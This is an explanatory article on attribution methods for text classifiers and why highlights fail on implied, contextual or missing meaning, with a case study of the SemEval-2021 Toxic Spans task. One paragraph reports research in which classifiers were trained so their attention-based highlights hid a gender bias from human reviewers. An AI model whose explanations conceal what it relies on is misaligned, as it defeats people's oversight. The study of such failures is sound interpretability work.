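# Why explanations of text classifiers fail when meaning is implied or depends on context

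## What does an explanation of a text classifier claim?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. People use classifiers to flag toxic comments, sort reviews into positive and negative, and file medical abstracts by topic. The model returns a label and usually a probability, but no reason. An explanation is meant to supply the reason, and the most common kind highlights the words that counted most towards the label.

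Explaining a classifier's decision works best when the reason is a word. It works less well when the writer only implies the deciding point, as in "I checked my watch twice before the titles had finished", which contains no word of dislike. It also works less well when a word's meaning depends on the words around it or on a situation that the text does not describe. To judge whether an explanation has failed in such cases, we first need to know what it claimed.

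### From tokens to a label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers the model learned in training. The network's layers combine these lists into one score per label. With two labels, a sigmoid function turns the score $f(x)$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. The classifier predicts the label with the higher probability.

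A large language model can also classify text. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the text. After the Krusty Krab question, for example, the model in the blog post gave "No" a probability of about 36%. To classify a review, someone puts it into a prompt that asks for a label and compares the probabilities of the label words. These probabilities are scores, so any method that explains scores applies to them too.

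### Three forms of explanation

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, uses a pair of sentences about a dog. In the first, a white race dog runs "on the track", and in the second it runs "around his yard". The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right label is "contradiction".

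A highlight marks or scores input words by their importance to the prediction. Here it might mark "track" and "yard". A rationale is a subset of the input's words that is meant to be enough to justify the label. A written explanation justifies the label in free text. The dataset gives this one: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither input sentence contains that fact, so no highlight or rationale could express it.

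Many authors use "highlight" and "rationale" interchangeably, but a rationale carries an extra commitment. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) builds that commitment into the model. One network selects words, a second network predicts from those words alone, and training penalises long or scattered selections. For a beer review with five stars for looks, the rationale should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On the appearance ratings, the best version kept 14% of the text, and 96% of what it kept was in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance.

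### How attribution methods get their numbers

The scores behind a highlight come from an attribution method, a procedure that computes one number $a_i$ for each word $i$. Leave-one-out is the simplest. Delete the word, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Take the sentence "The film is dreadful" and a classifier whose score for "negative" behaves as follows (the numbers are invented).

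| Word deleted | Text that remains | Score for "negative" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The film is dreadful | 2.9 | |
| The | film is dreadful | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| film | The is dreadful | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| is | The film dreadful | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| dreadful | The film is | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability of "negative" from 95% to 52%, so the explanation highlights that word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies this kind of test to three sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. "Dreadful" was among the three most important words for each classifier. A word's score is negative when deleting it makes the correct label more likely, as happened with "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

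The table shows two weaknesses of leave-one-out. Removing a word sometimes leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and the classifier may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word. The four scores also add up to 3.3, although the whole sentence scores only 2.9. If an empty text scores 0, the words together raise the score by 2.9, so their leave-one-out scores total 0.4 too much.

LIME deletes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate copies of the text with random words missing and record the classifier's score $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. They then fit the linear function that best predicts those scores from the list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept:

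$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies close to the original, which makes the fit local. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the highlight short. Ribeiro and his co-authors concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text.

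The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. With words as players, it averages the effect of adding word $i$ to every subset $S$ of the other words:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The three words other than "dreadful" form eight subsets to which it can be added. The empty subset and the subset containing all three get a weight of one quarter each, and the other six get one twelfth each. Leave-one-out uses only the comparison with the subset containing all three. Using all eight comparisons with these weights makes the words' scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a base value, 2.9 in the example.

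Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values guarantee that absent features get zero and that a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. They also found a way to weight LIME's altered copies of the text so that its regression returns Shapley values. They called their approach SHAP. A 20-word text has over a million subsets of words, so the software works from a sample.

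Gradient methods look inside the network and delete nothing. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as one nudges the numbers in a token's embedding. Writing $x_i$ now for that embedding, gradient times input is

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

which, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues point out in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the embedding to zero. The estimate goes wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it raised from 0 to 1.

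Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, the line passes through the stretch where the function rises, so the input gets the full score of 1. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For text, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest using an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word, as the baseline.

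All of these methods remain in use. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, describes SHAP and LIME as widely used for sentiment analysis and misogyny detection. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies SHAP, LIME, a form of leave-one-out and two gradient methods to a model that classifies abstracts without task-specific training. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME highlights display in right-to-left languages.

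Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers have recently adapted the main families of explanation methods to generative language models. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that Shapley values for these models require a couple of hundred model calls or more per explanation, and that some commercial models return no probabilities, which leaves only changes in the top answer to measure. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients on large language models follows a line from the zero baseline through inputs unlike anything in training, and its scores concentrate on the earliest tokens.

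### What a highlight asserts

Whatever the method, a highlight is a claim about how much particular words in a text moved the classifier's score. Because the claim is about the classifier, it can be correct even when the label is wrong, and that is when a highlight is most useful. The claim also applies to only one text, since "dreadful" may move the score by a different amount in the next review.

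The amounts measure how far a word moves the score compared with the word's absence. Each method represents absence in its own way, such as by deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral token or a vector of zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that a highlight means little until its author reports them. Most published highlights omit that information, at least in the picture that the reader sees.

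Another assumption, the one that matters most for language, is that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that work which treats heat maps as explanations makes this assumption, though they do not endorse it. A list with one number per word has no separate place for an interaction, which is the part of several words' combined effect that is not the sum of their separate effects.

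A rationale instead claims that the classifier would give nearly the same output from the chosen words alone. A written explanation claims whatever its sentences state. It can name a missing fact, as in the race track example, but its form doesn't guarantee that it describes the calculation that produced the label.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize many papers for failing to distinguish the two, though an explanation can have one property without the other.

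Ribeiro and his co-authors give an example of an explanation that is faithful but hardly plausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" did predict the class in the training data, where it occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the classifier was relying on irrelevant words.

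*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes the reverse case. Its classifiers labelled short biographies as "physician" or "surgeon" and were biased by gender. The highlights showed attention weights, numbers inside the network that govern how strongly it draws on each token. Shown the ordinary weights, three participants judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. The researchers then changed the training so that the attention weights no longer revealed the bias. The participants marked none of these predictions as influenced by gender, and they rated the new highlights only slightly less trustworthy than the original ones. Three people are too few for the percentages to mean much, but the case still shows that a convincing highlight can hide what a classifier does.

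Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is persuasive but false possibly the worst kind. In their example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. The judge cannot detect the problem by looking harder, because that would require knowing how the model reasons, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use removal tests, which delete the highlighted words and measure the change in the prediction, or plant rules in the training data so that they know the right highlight in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and some input will always expose the simplification.

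### Different methods, different words

Two explanation methods applied to the same classifier and the same text often disagree, so their highlights do not simply report a fact about the classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a film review from a standard sentiment dataset, classified by the language model BERT. The name "eastwood" is the most important word in the review when importance is measured by the length of the gradient vector. It has the lowest score of all under gradient times input and LIME, and falls in the middle under integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with a label could not tell from these scores whether the review supports the suspicion.

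Some disagreements between methods are only apparent. A vector's length has no sign, so a word that pushes hard against the label can come first in a ranking by length and last in a ranking that counts direction. But methods can also divide credit differently without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half because neither raises the output without the other. The researchers call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

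In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations ranked the features in the same order of importance.

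The problem persists in newer models. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares methods on two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP tended to rank words like "conference" and "scheduled" above "unable" and "shrieking", and integrated gradients left out "noise" and "constant" in a negative sentence. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), integrated gradients highlighted "wonderful" and "engaging" in a positive review, whereas an attention-based method favoured punctuation and a marker at the start of the input. The paper rates integrated gradients higher because its highlights match human intuition, which is a criterion of plausibility.

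*CALM* (2026) plots the 50 words with the highest average SHAP and LIME scores on a test set about stereotypes, and the two methods largely agree on words such as "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist". Averaging over a whole test set can hide differences on single texts, but the result is believable because such words keep much of their negative meaning in any context.

Phrases are harder to identify than single words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares what different methods highlight in film reviews classified by a Llama model. In one long negative review, a phrase determined the classification. The paper's proposed method highlighted that phrase, while the others tended to highlight single words in or near it, including "positive".

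## In what ways can an explanation fail?

An explanation can look wrong for several reasons, and the highlighted words alone rarely show which one applies. Suppose a classifier labels "I checked my watch four times before the interval" as praise for a play, and the explanation highlights "watch". The attribution method may have picked the wrong word, or the classifier may really have relied on "watch", perhaps because many recommendations in its training data contain it. To sort such cases, we can ask where the information that determines the correct label is found, and which part of the process lost it.

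### Where the deciding information lies

In "The film is dreadful", the label depends on a single word. In "not bad", it depends on both words. "Bad" alone is negative and "not" alone is neutral, but together they are mildly positive. In both examples, the text contains everything the reader needs to judge the sentiment.

The reply "Sure, great idea" expresses agreement after "Shall we book earlier next year?" but mockery after "Let's hold the barbecue in the hailstorm". The reply is the same both times, so the information that determines its meaning is in the earlier message.

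The remark about the watch contains no word of dislike, but a reader infers boredom from it. People can recognize a toxic post that contains no toxic word in the same way. Inference also draws on knowledge from outside the text, so separating this case from the previous one requires a rule. A workable rule is to assign a text to the previous case if it could easily deserve another label in another situation, as "Sure, great idea" could. The watch remark hardly could, so it counts as inference.

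Sometimes the deciding information is what the text leaves out. "The waiter was friendly and the parking was easy" is a damning restaurant review because it never mentions the food. Adding "and the food was superb" removes the criticism.

Attribution methods cannot mark what is missing from the input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A classifier may recognize an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks a spaniel's snout, but no pixel shows the missing snout. The paper's remedy is to compute the scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds, where the snout is present and can receive a negative score. Similarly, one could check whether praise of the food lowers the score for "negative"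 in restaurant reviews that contain it. This would reveal a general tendency of the classifier, but would not prove that the tendency mattered for the review about parking.

Classifiers can also miss what a text leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing, which was surprisingly hard for them. The paper suggests that this is because a model's attention can draw on tokens but not on a gap. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the reported wrong doses, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions.

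### Who fails

When an explanation fails, the classifier may never have used the information that determines the correct label, the explanation method may have left out information that the classifier did use, or the reader may have misread an accurate explanation. The same puzzling highlight can appear in all three cases, so telling them apart requires tests on the classifier.

The classifier's share of the failure matters most when meaning is implied. If the classifier missed the boredom in the watch remark, it must have based its label on something else, and a highlight on "watch" or "interval" may be faithful. Someone who grades highlights by how closely they match human choices would mark the explanation method down for this, and might replace it with one whose highlights look better but show less accurately what the classifier used. The classifier needs repair instead, for instance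 through training on more examples of implied criticism.

A classifier can also give the correct label for the wrong reason. If "four times" is common in complaints, as in "it broke four times", the classifier could label the watch remark negative because of that phrase, without any link to boredom.

Even a good classifier can depend on features that look irrelevant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the label but improve the prediction. Suppose the number of exclamation marks in a review reflects the writer's satisfaction $s$ plus a personal habit $h$, while the number in the writer's signature reflects only $h$. A classifier can recover satisfaction by subtraction:

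$$(s + h) - h = s$$

The signature should then get a large score, although on its own it carries no information about satisfaction. A reader who sees it highlighted will probably suspect an error.

To tell whether an explanation method has failed, we need to know what the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) made this possible for question answering by using passages that contradicted what the model had learned. When the model copied its answer from the passage, the method should have given the answer word a high score. The researchers examined 50 cases per dataset, across four datasets, where that word was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. In about half of the cases from two datasets, and a quarter from the other two, the method had favoured words in the question. Because the researchers selected only failures,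 these figures don't show how often methods fail.

An explanation based only on the input can miss the cause of an error. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sorts language models' errors by whether scores on the input reveal the cause, only a graph of influences between internal states does, or neither does. Scores on the input were enough to explain most errors on three of its four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of mathematics problems, a substantial fraction remained unexplained even with the graph.

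Readers draw unsupported conclusions mainly when they want to know something the explanation does not cover. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when the information they wanted was missing, they often invented assumptions about how the explanation worked and based an answer on those. Giving more explanations through a dashboard or a chatbot did not reliably correct these assumptions. In a later online study of 316 people, participants recognized unsupported conclusions significantly better when a chatbot explained why the conclusion did not follow and then supplied the missing information.

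Those explanations concerned tables of numbers, but people can make the same mistake when a text's meaning is implied. Someone who sees "watch" highlighted under a correct "negative" label may assume that the classifier connected the watch with boredom, but the highlight is evidence only that the word affected the score.

### The same words for different reasons

People who highlight the same words can have different reasons, too. *LITEX* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in natural language inference, the two-sentence task from the race track example. In one item, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One said that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

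The LiTEx taxonomy sorts written explanations into eight kinds of reason. Six are text-based: who or what a phrase refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, pragmatic implication, absence of mention and logical conflict. The other two rest on world knowledge, either facts or inferences from norms and typical causes. One annotator sorted 3,108 explanations of 1,002 items. For 613 of them, people who agreed on the label had given more than one kind of reason. On a separate set of 201 explanations, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.862, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

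Some reasons are text-based but cannot be shown with a highlight. LiTEx counts the inference that a girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot as text-based, although the first sentence never says "barefoot". It also counts reasons that rely on something the text doesn't mention. If the first sentence says that a man stands in front of a blue railing, and the second adds that the railing is in front of a frozen lake, the second may or may not be true, because the first mentions no lake. People who gave this kind of reason highlighted very little in the first sentence and more in the second, where the new claim appears. They could not highlight the missing support for that claim.

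The researchers also compared explanations written by language models with human ones. GPT-4o's average semantic similarity to the human explanations was 0.556 without guidance, 0.554 when it first predicted which words to highlight, and 0.608 when the prompt included the eight categories. The gain from the categories is modest, but it fits the tank top example, where knowing which words matter is not enough to identify the reason.

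### Sorting a classifier's errors

In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, De Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) collected reviews that BERT and four classifiers built on its representations all got wrong. They took 60 texts from each of three datasets, one of product reviews and two of film reviews. Four evaluators per text judged who had misclassified it and why.

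In their first answer, evaluators could blame the model, blame the human who supplied the label, or say "I don't know". They blamed the human label for 33% of the product errors and for 16.7% and 6.7% of the film errors. A wrong reference label is a source of error outside the explanation process. There may be no fault in the classifier, the method or the reader, but an evaluator who trusts the label will still look for one.

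The options for the second question included sarcasm, ambivalence, a lack of textual cues and a wrong prediction despite available cues. Ambivalence was the most common reason in product reviews, at 30%, while sarcasm was prominent only in film reviews. A second round sorted 52 errors made despite available cues into finer categories such as negation, contrast, comparison and world knowledge. In one film dataset, missing world knowledge accounted for a third of these errors.

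The study reports consensus of at least 86.7% on what was to blame and about 81% on why. These figures overstate the agreement, because two votes out of four counted as consensus if the other two evaluators disagreed with each other. The first question had three possible answers, so only a two-two split didn't count as consensus. Four people answering at random would reach consensus 78% of the time on that question and 65% of the time on the second, which had six options. The detailed counts are more convincing. For the product reviews, all four evaluators agreed on what was to blame in 33 of 60 texts, while random answers would produce about two such cases.

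Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, add SHAP scores to this kind of error analysis. They trained a Llama-2 model to detect sarcasm in political comments on Reddit. Its accuracy was 0.835, compared with a human average of 0.83. One person then read the SHAP scores for a sample of its predictions and sorted the errors into general, contextual and labelling errors.

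A contextual error is one where the model apparently lacked context. In one example, someone replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to the post "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton". The joke probably depends on Freeman having played God in *Bruce Almighty*. The model missed the sarcasm. According to SHAP, the actor's name made the model more likely to predict "sarcastic", and the mention of atheism made it less likely. The researchers suggest that the model either lacked the fact about the film or did not apply it. The SHAP scores can't show which, since either would leave the two parts of the joke unconnected.

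In another case, the model labelled "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic. The commenter was apparently serious, and many people did believe the 2016 US election was rigged. The researchers suggest that the model may have lost this background during training, failed to use it, or failed to identify which election the comment was about.

Integrated gradients typically credited line breaks and the marker at the start of the input. SHAP found more informative words for the same model, so it is reasonable to suspect that integrated gradients was at fault. But unless we know what the model used, we can't rule out that these tokens did affect its score.

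### Sorting failed explanations

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole process, from the model through the explanation method to the user, who gets little attention in error studies. On the system side, the paper distinguishes misleading explanations from contradictory ones. Contradictions can arise within one explanation, between explanations of similar inputs, or between methods. On the user's side, an explanation can be in the wrong format for the user's question, conflict with expert knowledge, or be misread because of a cognitive bias.

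Under one broad definition of failure, a wrong prediction counts as an explanation failure even if the explanation is faithful, because a user may accept the prediction. But the same explanation succeeds for someone debugging the classifier, because a faithful highlight on "watch" shows what to fix. We should therefore distinguish a wrong label from an accurate report of what caused it.

A correctly computed gradient can fail to answer the reader's question. Where the function is flat, for example, the gradient can give no credit to an input that mattered. Gradient methods are therefore not faithful by design just because a formula defines them.

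An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how method and reader can fail together. Let the score be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, so that the score depends on both. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit if the baseline sets both to 0, but gives the second input all the credit if the baseline sets the first to 1 and the second to 0. Both results are correct for their baselines, but they can mislead a reader who does not know which baseline the method used. Bove and her co-authors likewise argue that some failures come from a mismatch between parts rather than a defect in any one of them.

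### Where the schemes agree and where they don't

The three schemes for sorting reasons or errors use different names, but their categories roughly match the five places where the deciding information can be found.

| Deciding information | Reasons in LiTEx | Sentiment errors | Sarcasm errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | word meaning | new word | – |
| Combination of words | structure, logical conflict | idiom, negation, contrast, comparison | – |
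| Outside the text | – | – | contextual error |
| Inference | pragmatic implication, world knowledge | sarcasm, world knowledge | contextual error |
| Absence | absence of mention | lack of textual cues (in part) | – |

According to all three, the words of a text may not be enough, and both error studies found wrong reference labels. Users of *DECODE* (2026), a tool for checking automatic explanations of features inside a model, make related distinctions when they decide whether a feature's activation is noisy or the explanation missed syntax or context.

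The border between inference and outside context is unclear. The Freeman joke and the comment about rigging are both contextual errors, but the model was given the post about Freeman and needed only a fact about a film. The comment about rigging could be sincere or mocking depending on who wrote it and when. *CAuSE* (2025), which generates written explanations for classifiers of images with text, has a similar category for implicit meaning. Its explanations called a meme offensive but did not identify the antisemitism, because neither the image nor the text mentioned the Holocaust. A model can learn history in training, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that no model could identify the antisemitism without that context. It is also unclear from the example whether the classifier or the explanation generator lacked the connection.

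Missing information is just as awkward. The restaurant review gets its label because it doesn't mention the food. De Andrade and her co-authors use "Big biggg large shoes as expected and loose fitting" to illustrate a lack of cues, and perhaps nothing decides its label. A buyer who wanted loose shoes would be pleased, but the review doesn't say whether this buyer did, and that missing information could equally well count as outside context.

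Readers can disagree even about whether an explanation relies on the text or on world knowledge. One LiTEx annotator classified "Poses is different from walks" as factual knowledge and the other as logical conflict. A follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied the taxonomy to two more datasets, again with high agreement between annotators (kappas of 0.828 and 0.792). But the people who had written the explanations differed widely in the kinds of reasons they gave. In one dataset, one person relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Some pairs of writers both cited absence of mention but chose different labels, because one took the missing information to leave the question open and the other took it as a contradiction. For texts like these, one person's highlight is a poor standard for judging a classifier's explanation,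 because another careful reader might have marked different words.

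## What can be highlighted when the deciding information is not written down?

A highlight can mark only words that the text contains. If a comment is toxic purely by implication, there may be no word to mark, in which case the correct answer is to highlight nothing. A 2021 competition included hundreds of toxic comments where the reference answer highlighted nothing, but many systems marked words in them anyway.

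### The Toxic Spans task

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Toxic Spans task at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. The task's comments came from Civil Comments, a comment platform for online publications that closed in 2017 and left more than two million comments. Raters had judged about 30,000 of them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave a discussion. The task used 10,629 of these toxic comments: 7,939 for training, 690 for practice and 2,000 for testing.

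Crowd workers then highlighted the word sequences that made a post toxic, using posts that earlier raters had judged toxic. Workers who thought that the post was not toxic, or that all of it should be highlighted, were supposed to tick a box and highlight nothing. The organizers wanted seven workers per post, but some training posts had only two and some test posts only three. In the reference answer, a character counted as toxic if most of the post's workers had highlighted it. Agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.61 on a sample of 35 posts.

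After the vote, some posts had no characters marked as toxic. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) reports 485 such posts in the training set (6.1%). For the test set, *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) and *UIT-ISE-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Luu and Nguyen, 2021) both give a share of 19.7%, or about 394 posts.

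The score for a post combined precision $P$, the share of the system's marked characters that were in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference characters that the system marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system's final score was its average over all test posts. The scoring formula does not work when the reference answer is empty, so on those posts the organizers gave a system full marks if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything. The reference answer was empty for 19.7% of posts, so a system that marked at least one word in every post could score at most 80.3%. A system that never marked anything would have scored 19.7%, which is more than the 12.22% that the organizers got by marking characters at random.

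### How well a list of insults did

Ninety-one teams submitted valid predictions. The table shows some of the scores.

| System | Learned from marked spans? | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three BERT-based models, combined by vote (winner) | yes | 70.83 |
| Median team | – | 67.58 |
| List of 119 words | yes | 64.98 |
| BERT classifier explained with SHAP | no | 59.87 |
| Linear classifier explained with LIME | no | 59.21 |
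| Older recurrent network explained with attention | no | 50.07 |
| Random marking | no | 12.22 |

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, built both the winning system and the word list. To make the list, they calculated how often each word in the training posts fell inside a toxic span:

$$\text{toxicity}(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in toxic spans}}{\text{all occurrences of } w}$$

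One system used a list of the 119 words that scored above 0.5 and marked them wherever they appeared in a test post. It ignored context, yet it came within six points of the winner and had slightly higher average precision (76.71% against 75.01%). Most toxic spans in the training set are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times, so a system can do well by recognizing common insults.

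Much of what the larger models learned also seems to be vocabulary. Schouten and colleagues trained BERT to mark toxic spans in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, and then tested it on the SemEval posts. It scored 25.7%, while the same kind of model trained on SemEval data scored 64.4%. A ready-made list of abusive words, built without either dataset, scored 46.1%.

Pluciński and Klimczak (2021) describe the SHAP entry in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They used a BERT classifier trained only to label whole comments, computed SHAP scores for the words in each test post, and marked the words that scored above a threshold. Their best system, which learned from marked spans, scored 68.59%, almost nine points higher. The competition measured plausibility, because it compared highlights with human choices, so the gap does not show that SHAP described the classifier badly.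 If a comment contains two insults and the classifier needs only one to reach its label, highlighting just that one may describe the classifier correctly, but the competition would penalize the missing insult.

### Why systems marked words anyway

Teams often complained in their reports about the posts with empty reference answers. In *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021) found that their system had marked a span in 295 test posts with empty reference answers, about three quarters of all such posts. Their official score was 65.73%. Leaving those 295 posts unmarked would have raised it to about 80.5%, far above the winning score.

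One cause was the training data, in which 94% of posts contained a toxic span. Systems trained on it learned to mark a span, but the share of posts without one was three times as high in the test set. The organizers also supplied only toxic posts, so marking something seemed likely to be right. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, one team observed that systems had learned to mark the words with the most negative sentiment. Such words are easy to find even in a post whose toxicity is implied.

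Attribution methods add another cause, because they score every word and someone has to decide how high a score must be for the word to count as toxic. Pluciński and Klimczak remark that tuning this threshold somehow forced their explanation methods to mark a certain number of words. This happens because the scores in each post add up to 1. Attention weights already do, and SHAP gave better results after they rescaled its scores to do the same. If $n$ scores add up to 1, the largest must be at least $1/n$. The best threshold for their attention-based system was 0.12, so in any post of eight tokens or fewer, at least one token was bound to pass it. Rescaling also removes the difference between a post where one word mattered a great deal and a post where no word mattered much.

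Schouten and colleagues measured how often attribution methods mark no words in a text. On HateXplain, they chose the thresholds that worked best for toxic posts and then applied the methods to non-toxic posts. Integrated gradients left only 7% of the non-toxic posts unmarked, and LIME left 0.3%. When the researchers retuned the settings to do well on both kinds of post, integrated gradients left 40.2% of the non-toxic posts unmarked, but its score on toxic posts fell from 54.0% to 34.3%. No single threshold separated the words that made a post toxic from the highest-scoring words in a non-toxic post.

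Luu and Nguyen ran a toxicity classifier on each post and returned an empty answer if it labeled the post harmless. This filter raised their score from 61.32% to 62.23%, equivalent to about 18 more posts going from zero to full marks. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not help with posts that are toxic by implication, because such posts are still toxic and should pass through. The system would need to detect both that the post is toxic and that no particular words in it are to blame.

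### What an empty reference answer can mean

Many of the 394 test posts may not be examples of implied toxicity. One of the organizers' examples of a post with an empty answer is "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". Luu and Nguyen list another, which calls Donald Trump a loser. When their span-marking model ran alone, it marked "loser", which scores zero. When they added a filter, it classified the post as harmless, so the system returned an empty answer and received full marks even though the post contains an insult.

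Majority voting can leave an insult out of the reference answer even when most workers highlighted one. Suppose six workers see the post about the glove. Two highlight "despicable", two highlight "trash", and two highlight nothing. Four have marked an insult, but each word has only two votes, so the reference answer is empty. The published data include individual ratings, so one could check how often this happened. Pavlopoulos and colleagues say only that the voting procedure may have contributed to the number of empty answers.

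The tick box adds another ambiguity, because workers left a post unmarked both when they considered it harmless and when they considered it toxic from beginning to end. These opposite judgements produce the same reference answer. Some posts may also be toxic only as a reply to an earlier message.

The difference between the training and test sets is another reason to doubt that empty answers mainly reflect implied toxicity. The share of empty answers tripled from the training set to the test set, although the posts came from the same platform and were about equally toxic. Paraschiv and colleagues looked up the original toxicity ratings and found averages of 0.843 and 0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 17 of the 2,000 test posts had a rating below 0.75. If implied toxicity were the main cause, we would expect similar shares in both sets, so the increase suggests that something about the annotation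 differed. In HateXplain, where annotators highlighted the words that justified their label, only about 3% of the toxic posts have no span.

Errors in the reference answers affect other posts too. Schouten and colleagues examined samples of wrong predictions and doubted the reference answer in 23.5% of those from SemEval and 40.9% of those from HateXplain. In *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), which tested prompted language models on toxic content, three annotators checked 100 wrongly marked posts. In some, the model had found a toxic span that was missing from the reference answer.

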